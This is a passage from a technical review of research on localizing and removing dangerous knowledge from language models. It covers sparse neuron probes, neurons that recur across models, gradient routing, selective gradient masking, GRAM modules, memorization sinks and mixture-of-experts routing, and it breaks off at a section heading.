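An ordinary probe can draw on every neuron in a layer, but Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which may draw on at most *k* neurons. For each feature and layer, they took these steps:

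1. Collect text with and without the feature, such as French and other languages, and record the activity of the MLP neurons.
2. Keep the neurons whose average activity differs most between the two kinds of text.
3. Train a probe on these neurons, drop those with the smallest weights and train again, going from 256 neurons down to one.
4. Score each probe on new text by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases it finds).

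If a probe labels 100 passages as French, 90 of them correctly, and there are 120 French passages in all, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.82.

The researchers tested over 100 features and found that, on average, they could read a feature from fewer neurons in larger models. This was clearest for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupations. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size, and a few very simple features of the text were easier to read from few neurons in the smallest models.

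Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences. Models may learn features roughly in order of usefulness, so that even the smallest learn parts of speech but only larger ones learn people's occupations. A larger model may also split a feature. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and all-caps shouting online. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons, although each is more specialized. Splitting need not make removal harder, because an engineer can delete several neurons as easily as one if those neurons do little else.

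In the early layers, many neurons responded to a large assortment of unrelated phrases. The phrase "social security" could still be identified from three of these neurons, because it was the only phrase tested that strongly activated all three. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text or code in the programming language Go.

### Neurons that recur in different models

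A probe can only find features that a researcher has thought to test. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, needed no list of features, because they looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models. Two such models are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features in the same neuron. If a neuron in one model has a close counterpart in another, it probably represents something that both models found useful. The researchers matched neurons as follows:

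1. Run the same 10 million tokens of text through two models of similar size. The models may cut the text into tokens at different points, so average each neuron's activity over stretches of text that both models can share.
2. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
3. Match two neurons only if each is the other's closest counterpart.

Dravid and colleagues call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons. They compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of matched neurons, *R*, closely followed a power law:

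R = c · N^α.

Here *N* is the average number of neurons in the two models, *c* is a constant, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families compared. Since α is below 1, the number of matched neurons grows more slowly than the network. If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so their share of the network falls to about 40% of what it was. Over the whole range of sizes, a fiftyfold increase in neurons, the number of matched neurons would grow about tenfold and their share would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

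The matching procedure does not seem to produce this pattern. Untrained networks had very few matches, with no trend by size. When the researchers shuffled one model's activity so that it no longer lined up with the text, only 20 to 100 matches remained. The trend held when they required a match across three model families, and appeared in image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

However, the number of matches did not rise steadily in DINOv3, a family of image models whose training puts extra constraints on internal representations. The law therefore seems to depend on how a model is trained. The language models were all trained only to predict text, without the further training that produces an assistant, and none was a mixture-of-experts model.

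### Matched neurons become more selective

Larger models had more matched neurons, and those neurons were more selective. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. Their measure, excess kurtosis, is high when a neuron aligns closely with a few tokens and barely with the rest. Its average rose with model size for matched neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen, and stayed near zero for unmatched neurons.

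For image models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As models grew, the share of neurons that passed rose among matched neurons and fell among the rest. This test is fairly lenient. Gurnee and colleagues warn that anyone who looked only at the top 20 examples for one of their phrase neurons would miss most of what that neuron responds to.

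Matched neurons in larger language models also responded more to specialized text. The researchers collected the 20 passages that activated each matched neuron in Pythia most strongly. In larger models, more of these passages were code or mathematics, relative to how common each is in the text, and fewer were general prose or conversation. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift. The researchers grouped biomedical papers with court opinions, patents and other formal text, so the results don't show whether neurons for biology became more common.

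One matched neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responded to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activity alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 for random selection. Training GPT-2 on the functions the matched neuron selected worked almost as well as training it on the true JavaScript set. A neuron that recognized virology as reliably could help a developer filter data, even if deleting that neuron removed no knowledge of virology from the model.

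### Why most neurons stay mixed

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law as the result of features competing for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much a clean representation of the feature lowers the training loss, and assume that the feature at rank *r* has an importance *w*ᵣ proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score *s*ᵣ. In the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, this is the variation due to the feature divided by the variation due to everything else. Training is assumed to maximize

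Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very mixed signal is worth more than further purifying a clean one. The limit means that twice as many neurons allow twice as much isolation in total. The best allocation is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff *r*₀, and zero for all the others. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If a neuron finds a match whenever its feature's isolation exceeds some threshold, the number of matched neurons grows at the same rate. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

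For example, suppose β is 2, the threshold for a match is 3 and the cutoff is at rank 100. Quadrupling the number of neurons then moves the cutoff to about rank 200.

| Rank of feature | Isolation in the smaller network | Isolation with four times as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The number of features that reach the threshold doubles from 50 to 100, while their share of the neurons halves. Features that were already isolated become much less mixed with others, and the feature at rank 90 now has a neuron largely to itself. The feature at rank 300 is still as mixed as before.

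This explanation accounts for both the power law and the growing selectivity, but the evidence is indirect. Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately, so any exponent below 1 would have fitted. They reproduced the predicted growth in simulations, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated networks. The explanation also assumes that even the largest networks represent more features than they have neurons.

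### Do whole subjects separate?

Dangerous knowledge covers a whole subject rather than a single unit like a matched neuron. *DART-ing Through the Drift* (Tyagi, Cen and colleagues, 2026) includes a small comparison of subjects in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its method, DART, speeds up a model by switching off MLP neurons that seem unnecessary for the current text. The researchers gave each model a short prompt from one MMLU subject, kept the half of its neurons that responded most strongly, and tested the reduced model on 20 subjects.

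Neurons chosen for one subject often worked nearly as well for another in the smaller model, but a subject's own neurons had more of an advantage in the larger one. For example, the larger model answered questions on world religions best with that subject's own neurons, and noticeably worse with those chosen for most other subjects. Tyagi and colleagues conclude that larger models keep subjects more separate. Related subjects still overlapped in the larger model, where the neurons chosen for high school mathematics also worked well for statistics, accounting and econometrics.

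Two models are too few to establish a trend. They come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them, and Tyagi and colleagues judged the pattern from colored charts without reporting a measure of overlap. They acknowledge that the results also depend on the prompts and test questions. Each set of neurons they compared contains half of all the neurons in the model, and two sets that large would share half their members even if chosen at random. The test could therefore reveal a preference for some neurons, but not whether knowledge about religion is confined to a small number of them.

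Elsewhere in the same paper, Tyagi and colleagues give a different account of larger models, in which redundant neurons with overlapping content make them more resilient. When they switched off 70% of the MLP neurons, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's MMLU score fell from 82% to 52%, while the 4-billion-parameter version's fell from 76% to 40%. Both accounts could be true if a larger model separates subjects from one another but has spare neurons for each. Separation would reduce the damage to other subjects when one is removed, but redundancy would require an engineer to find and remove more neurons.

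*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) covers a wider range of model sizes but much simpler content. Conklin used Wikipedia text to measure how much Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters place the vectors for different two- or three-token sequences in separate regions. The measurements used 32-dimensional slices of the vectors to compare models of different widths fairly. Larger models separated the sequences more.

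A second comparison used versions of BERT that differed only in width or only in depth. Widening the vectors made the sequences more separate, but adding layers had no clear effect on them. Both changes made single tokens less separate, perhaps because the vectors carried more information about the surrounding words. Two models with the same number of parameters may therefore separate sequences or tokens to different degrees, depending on their width and depth.

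### Where would a dangerous topic fall?

In the model proposed by Dravid and colleagues, a feature's rank matters. A neuron that detects text about viruses could rank fairly high, because such text is common enough for recognizing it to be useful. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that do similar work for French and for patent documents. A particular laboratory result is useful in very few texts and would rank much lower. Gurnee and colleagues likewise expect important features to be more likely than niche facts to get a neuron of their own.

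Rare facts would therefore stay among the mixed neurons for a long time as models grow. With an exponent of 0.6, a feature ranked ten times lower than another needs about 46 times as many neurons to reach the same isolation. A large model could thus have a selective neuron for the topic of virology while the details that matter for an attack remain in superposition. (GRAM, a training method that the next section describes, tries to separate such knowledge deliberately, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.)

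Mixed neurons do not rule out separate weights, and there is some reason to expect rare knowledge to be less entangled in larger models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that small models fail at rare tasks because training on frequent tasks keeps undoing what they learn about the rare ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that each batch of ordinary text undoes 10% of a rare update in a small model and 1% in a large one. After 50 batches, the small model has kept 0.5% of the update and the large one 61%, which it can build on when the topic next appears. In an experiment, longer gaps between a task's examples led to worse learning even when their overall frequency was held constant, as this explanation predicts.

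If ordinary training hardly disturbs the update in a large model, deleting that knowledge should cause less collateral damage, as with the rarely repeated passages that Eichin and colleagues studied. The same process would leave a larger model with more dangerous knowledge to remove.

### Selective but not necessary

Even if a dangerous topic has its own neurons, deleting them may not remove the model's knowledge of it. Dravid and colleagues used the JavaScript neuron to select data, but they did not test whether the model could still write JavaScript with that neuron switched off. Their results concern what can be read from the neuron, but removal depends on where the knowledge is stored.

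When Gurnee and colleagues switched off one French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while the loss on text in other languages barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching off one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a network with 43 times as many neurons. French may therefore take up about the same share of both networks, and an engineer may need to delete about 40 neurons in the larger one to do the same damage. This estimate is based on one neuron in each model and holds only if the effects of separate deletions add up.

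Gurnee and colleagues also switched off individual neurons from which they could read facts about people, such as a person's occupation. This had very little effect on the model's ability to state those facts. They suggest that earlier layers may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron merely responded to it, or that other neurons did the same job. In either case, deleting a neuron that responds selectively to a fact would not remove that fact from the model.

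Few deletion and unlearning results cover models of different sizes, and none suggests that removal gets easier with scale. Chang and colleagues' deletions harmed other memorized passages more in Pythia than in the smaller GPT-2 XL, but the two models were also trained on different text. LACUNA tested two models from the same family. SimNPO did far more general damage to the larger one, while unlearning restricted to the right weights did little damage to either.

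## Can training confine dangerous knowledge to removable parts?

A developer can choose where a model will store dangerous knowledge before training it, rather than search for that knowledge afterwards. Neuroscientists did something similar when they steered a mouse's fear memory into neurons they could later kill. For language models, developers can use gradient routing, a training method that restricts which weights chosen data can update. If dangerous text updates only one small region of the network, the developer can delete that region after training.

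Data filtering is the usual standard for judging unlearning, and it is also the baseline for gradient routing. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it held up better on average than circuit breaking against one type of automatically generated attack prompt. Its main weakness is that it depends on labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Flagging fewer documents would spare more harmless text but let more hazardous text through. Filtering also produces only one version of a model, so a developer who wants a more knowledgeable version for vetted virologists has to train it separately.

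### Masking the gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set out the method, which has three stages:

1. Label the data: mark the documents or words that carry the knowledge to confine.
2. Mask the gradients: run the model on all text as usual, but when calculating the weight changes for labeled text, block the gradients outside the chosen region.
3. Ablate the region: delete it after training.

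In ordinary training, the gradient for a neuron's output *v* arrives through every later value *u* that depends on it. Gradient routing gives each of these connections a multiplier α:

G(v) = Σ α · G(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where G is the gradient of the loss after masking. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training, while an α of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection. The multipliers can differ from one piece of text to the next. They affect only what the network learns from a text, so the whole network still takes part in predicting every word.

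Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove a topic from a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was all the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the total. The researchers added extra neurons to some layers and routed the forget set to them. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. They then retrained it on 64 forest stories to test how well the removal lasted. Removal by filtering lasted best when every forest story had a label, but gradient routing did better when some labels were missing. However, gradient routing made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

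In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "PCR", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on WMDP's biology texts by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by even more, 1.94, evidently because the rest of the network had come to depend on these neurons. A short period of training on web text reversed most of the increase in loss on ordinary text.

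The researchers then retrained the model on two of the biology texts. Its loss on other biology texts stayed 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text, so some of what the model had lost was specific to biology. But a rise of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the right next token by only about a sixth, and retraining on two texts is a very mild test of whether the model can relearn what it lost.

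### Why unlabeled text ends up in the same place

When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the lasting rise in loss was almost as large, at 0.17. So the neurons had also learned about virology from words that had not been routed to them. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the vector that passes between layers. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were among the words most closely aligned with that position.

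Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for a model's tendency to learn unlabeled material in the region trained on related labeled material. They suggest that training on labeled text creates features in that region that also help predict related unlabeled text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

Suppose that predicting a word in a virology paper takes a signal of 10, and that labeled papers have already trained the region to supply 9. When the model trains on an unlabeled paper, the region is active and leaves an error of 1 instead of 10. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so the ordinary weights change only a tenth as much as they would without the region.

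An older design called DEMix, by contrast, gives each subject its own MLP block in every layer and activates only one of them at a time. When Cloud and colleagues left some forest stories unlabeled, DEMix ran those stories through the block for ordinary text, with the forest block switched off. The forest block therefore could not reduce the error on them, and DEMix showed no absorption.

Absorption is the main reason to expect gradient routing to work better than filtering when labels are incomplete. A dangerous document that a filter misses can change any weight in the model. Under gradient routing, much of what the model learns from that document should end up in the region the developer will delete.

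### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. SGTM reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the dangerous subject and divides the training text into three classes.

| Class of text | Forward pass | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
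| Confidently labeled as dangerous | Whole network active | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labeled as harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Uncertain or unlabeled | Whole network active | All weights |

Under the rule for harmless text, the model trains on some of that text with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. This addresses the dependence that caused so much damage in the virology test.

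SGTM also masks gradients at a different point than the method of Cloud and colleagues, who blocked them at the neurons' activities, which also cut off the learning signal to earlier layers. Their method still let dangerous text update the second matrix of each MLP block, and they masked only some layers. In SGTM, Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally and then discard the changes to unreserved weights in every layer.

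To measure how much dangerous knowledge ends up in the unreserved weights, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, which here was 0.7%. By the same definition, filtering has a leakage of 100%, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

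Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues also found that, without a mask, unlabeled Spanish text would mainly change the reserved weights, which is direct evidence of absorption. But Spanish shares few words with English, so it should be much easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology, 3.7% of the text, as the subject to remove. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they included the errors a real classifier makes. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They treated a random tenth of the non-biology articles as clearly harmless and the rest as uncertain.

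They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology, while the strict one also removed those labeled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environmental science. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is how much less training an unfiltered model would need to match it.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
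| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The penalties for filtering are negative on other topics because the filtered models trained on more text about those topics in place of the removed text. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and preserved much more of the related subjects. However, the weak filter removed nearly as much biology as SGTM and preserved the related subjects far better. Shilov and colleagues claim that SGTM offers the best trade-off because, throughout training, it had a higher loss on biology than the other models did at the same loss on retained topics. Removing articles on military subjects gave a similar result.

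To test relearning, they also trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text and counted the steps until it matched the unfiltered model's original loss on biology.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as much retraining to undo as RMU, but no more than strict filtering. The SGTM model was slightly worse than the filtered models on general topics, which might have slowed its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early. This gave all the models similar general ability at the start. SGTM then withstood retraining for about as long as the weak filter. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, so the model may still have kept some biology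 knowledge in an easily recoverable form.

### A removable module for each subject

SGTM reserves one region, but a developer may want to control access to several subjects separately. In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. In every layer, GRAM adds extra neurons for each restricted subject, in the form of a small MLP beside the main one:

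output = E₀(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

*E*₀ is the main MLP, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training follows two rules:

- On text from a restricted subject, the main network and that subject's module are active. The module always learns from the text, but the main network learns only some of the time.
- On general text, the main network is active and always learns. Some of the time, a random module is also active and learns, so that general ability does not come to depend on which modules are on.

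Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version, in which the main network never learns from restricted text. But in the most realistic experiment, the main network learned from half of the restricted batches. Learning from those batches makes the model better at the subject, but it also leaves more knowledge of the subject in the main network after a developer deletes the module.

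Roland and colleagues measure performance with the compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on all the data (the baseline):

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

To calculate it, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss *L* after *s* training steps,

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

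and solve it for the number of steps that corresponds to any given loss. *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a subject as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training, which corresponds to a compute penalty of 40%. A model that beats the baseline has a ratio above 1.

In the first experiment, models with 26 million parameters learned from children's stories on 48 topics, four of which each had their own module. When the researchers kept only the module for "Alien Encounters", GRAM had a ratio of 0.99 on that topic, the same as a filtered model, which was trained without the other three topics. On "A Deadline or Time Limit", one of the removed topics, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. A model that has never seen a topic can still do fairly well on it, because predicting any story mostly takes ordinary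 English, so GRAM's ratio on a removed topic should be compared with the filtered model's rather than with zero.

The table gives average ratios for the stories. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
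| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Retraining brought the MaxEnt model almost back to the baseline, while GRAM and filtering resisted retraining about equally well. GRAM still kept topics separate when Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, though scores on removed topics rose somewhat.

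On the same stories, the results depended heavily on whether the main network was allowed to learn from restricted text. When it never learned from that text, the average ratio was 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always did, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89, and retraining raised the ratio on removed topics to 0.97, so the modules no longer confined much of the restricted knowledge.

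### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the main MLP. Because the ordinary training text included scientific papers, a model could not do better on the restricted papers just by learning how papers are laid out.

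Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with MaxEnt, with separately filtered models, and with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to a frozen model. For LoRA, they trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained one adapter for each restricted subject. On average over five configurations, GRAM and LoRA both came close to the filtered models' performance on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Both also resisted retraining on 512 passages (about half a million tokens) from each removed subject, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

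Roland and colleagues also raised the weight on a module gradually from 0 to 1. The model's ratio on that module's subject rose to about 1, while its ratio on general text barely changed. For virology, the ratio reached about 0.98 with GRAM and 0.95 with LoRA. In sentences the researchers chose as illustrations, removing a module mainly raised the loss on words related to its subject. These included "latency" and "viral" for virology, in a sentence about herpes virus, "attack" and "misclassify" for cybersecurity, and "fission" for nuclear physics.

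LoRA's results suggest that gradient routing is not essential when the labels are complete, because a developer can instead filter the restricted subjects out of the main training text and train add-ons on them afterwards. In a test on 100-million-parameter models, the choice between small MLPs and LoRA adapters for the removable parts also made little difference, and the training procedure mattered more.

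GRAM did better than LoRA in two situations. With all four modules on, GRAM scored as high on virology as it did with only the virology module on, while switching on all four LoRA adapters lowered scores on every subject. GRAM also did better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from half of the data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabeled text as general text. For GRAM, they kept every module active on unlabeled text and updated all the weights.

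| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | not given here | 0.85 |

Absorption would explain GRAM's advantage, because training on the labeled half of the text would have made each module useful for predicting the unlabeled half. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly. They also had to change the design for this run, making each module 1.25% as wide as an ordinary MLP.

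### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the kept subject. They increased the amount of training text with model size and held the restricted text at 1% of the general text. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. With all three methods, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, so larger models were further behind their own baselines. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on a specialist subject mostly by learning general language, while a large model also learns the specialist content, which it can't pick up from general text.

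These ratios are relative, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. In an invented example, a small baseline has a loss of 3.5 on virology and its filtered counterpart has 3.6, while a large baseline has 2.5 and its filtered counterpart 2.9. The large filtered model is further behind its baseline, but it still predicts virology text better than the small model trained on it. Safety depends on how much help a model can give, so a falling ratio does not show that larger models with a module removed are less dangerous.

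The larger models also resisted retraining better, but this is partly because the attack used half a million tokens at every model size. That is about a fifth of the virology text that the smallest model trained on, and about 0.2% of what the largest trained on. The results for the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters each come from a single run.

### Repeated text

A model can also memorize passages it sees many times, such as private or copyrighted text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried strict gradient masking on such text. Repeated stories could update only a set of memory neurons, and all other stories could update only the general neurons. The resulting model was worse at new stories than an ordinary one, because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memory neurons made it worse still, because they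 had been active while the general neurons learned and the two sets had adapted to each other.

Memorization sinks avoid both problems by letting the general neurons learn from everything, much as example-tied dropout does in image classifiers:

1. Give each passage an identification number.
2. Use that number to pick a fixed subset of the sink neurons, which is active whenever the passage appears.
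3. Let the general neurons and the active sink neurons all learn from the passage.
4. Switch off all the sinks after training.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the memory of a passage collects in its sink neurons because of interference, though nothing forces it there. Between appearances of the passage, the general neurons train on many other texts, which partly erase what they learned from it. The passage's sink neurons are inactive for much of that time, so they retain more of it. The general neurons still retain what many passages have in common, because other texts keep reinforcing it.

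Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text with some repeated stories. An ordinary model had a much lower loss on the repeated stories than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap, but some memorization remained in the general neurons. With the sinks off, the model still did about as well on new stories as an ordinarily trained one. In a smaller test, the method still worked when up to 10% of repeated appearances had wrong identification numbers, but not when 50% did.

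Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extended the method to whole sources, such as articles or a series of books, in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 general neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, and each article used 100 of the sinks, so by the k²/N rule two articles share 1.25 sinks on average. Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts found only in that article and spared facts also found in others, much as retraining without the article would. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

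This method is well suited to removing one source from a model, but it would leave much dangerous knowledge in place. A virology result that appears in 50 papers would remain in the model after any one of them was removed. A developer could instead treat all of virology as a single source, as in the Harry Potter test, but would then need reliable labels for the subject. The general neurons would also still learn from every virology paper. SGTM prevents this for labeled text, and GRAM can limit it.

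### Cost, label errors and later training

If a developer wants only one model without the dangerous knowledge, filtering uses fewer computing resources. Shilov and colleagues estimate that SGTM needs 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Roland and colleagues kept GRAM's total training computation equal to the baseline's by training on slightly less text, but four modules increase the number of weights in the MLP blocks by about 40%. They reply that the training computation does not depend on the number of versions. One training run with four modules allows 16 combinations of subjects, while filtering needs a separate run for each.

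*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise lists a second model for trusted users as an advantage of confining knowledge. But such a model is useful only if it knows the restricted subject well. Before ablation, Shilov and colleagues' main SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because so few of its weights could learn from biology articles. Loosening the masks lowered this penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after ablation to 88%, below that of either filter.

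GRAM would also complicate the training of a large model. For efficiency, developers often add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. When each group of batches contained only one kind of text, a 200-million-parameter GRAM model had a ratio of 0.75 on kept subjects. Mixing kinds of text within each group, while keeping their gradients separate, raised the ratio to 1.11. Roland and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to avoid this complexity, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

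The researchers' main answer to label errors is absorption, but most of their evidence comes from labels they removed at random. Real classifiers make systematic errors. One might catch most papers on human viruses but miss nearly all those on animal viruses, leaving few labeled examples to draw knowledge from the missed papers into the module. Cloud and colleagues' virology test is mildly reassuring because they routed only 20 tokens and still affected the model's predictions of other words. The Wikipedia test is better evidence because it used a real classifier, although biology is a much broader target than the most dangerous parts of virology. Roland and colleagues list systematic label errors as an open question.

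Label errors can also weaken methods that build on filtering. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training against medical text, in models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Limiting this training to medical words harmed the model's knowledge of biology less but made the removed knowledge easier to restore. In this method, a classifier's mistakes affect both what the model learns and what it is trained against, but the experiments did not vary the classifier's quality.

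All the language-model tests of SGTM and GRAM ended with ordinary next-token training. Developers usually then train a model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing during later training in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to confine unwanted behavior rather than dangerous knowledge. If later training taught the main network the same subject as a module, removing the module might no longer remove the knowledge. Developers would probably have to label and route the later training data too.

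The tests also measured how well models predict text rather than whether they can help with an attack. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters but also relied on prediction loss. A model that predicts virology papers badly may still be able to answer some dangerous questions or infer part of the missing knowledge.

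## Can knowledge already spread through a model be moved and then removed?

Gradient routing must be planned before pretraining, so it can't help with models that have already learned virology and computer security without it. Pretraining them again would be very expensive. In October 2026, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed REX, a method for confining the knowledge after pretraining. REX adds new parts to a finished model, trains the model to use them for a dangerous subject, and deletes them before release. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent language models.

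### How a router chooses experts

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, in place of one large block. A router scores every expert for the current token, and only the *K* experts with the highest scores run. The scores are r = W_r x, where *x* is the token's vector and *W*_r has one row for each expert. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), with gᵢ = e^(rᵢ) / Σ e^(rⱼ),

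where both sums cover only the chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and *K* is 2, the first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 such layers with 256 experts each, and eight run per token. A token therefore passes through 320 of 10,240 experts, as well as the attention heads and a shared expert in each layer that always runs.

Experts are natural candidates for removal because routing depends on the subject of the text. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares the 64 experts per layer that a 35-billion-parameter model used most for Wikipedia text with the 64 it used most for code. The two sets shared 16% of their members, fewer than the 25% expected by chance. But even the most-used half of the experts received only 81–89% of the routing, so no small group processed all of either kind of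 text.

Experts that a model often uses for one subject also handle others. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when gpt-oss-20b would choose a given expert and grouped them by meaning. They fell into 11 groups on average, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and about 17 for a random set of features. The paper suggests that unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together, much as rare features can share neurons. Training also usually penalizes uneven use of the experts, and this penalty can spread one subject over many of them.

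Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found clearer specialization among individual neurons. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of expert neurons that contributed most to the output on each kind of text, such as medicine or code. Selections from two samples of the same kind overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. For each kind of text, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for that kind alone. Deleting those experts would also remove neurons used for other subjects, and would leave some of the target subject's neurons in other experts.

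### Unlearning inside an existing expert

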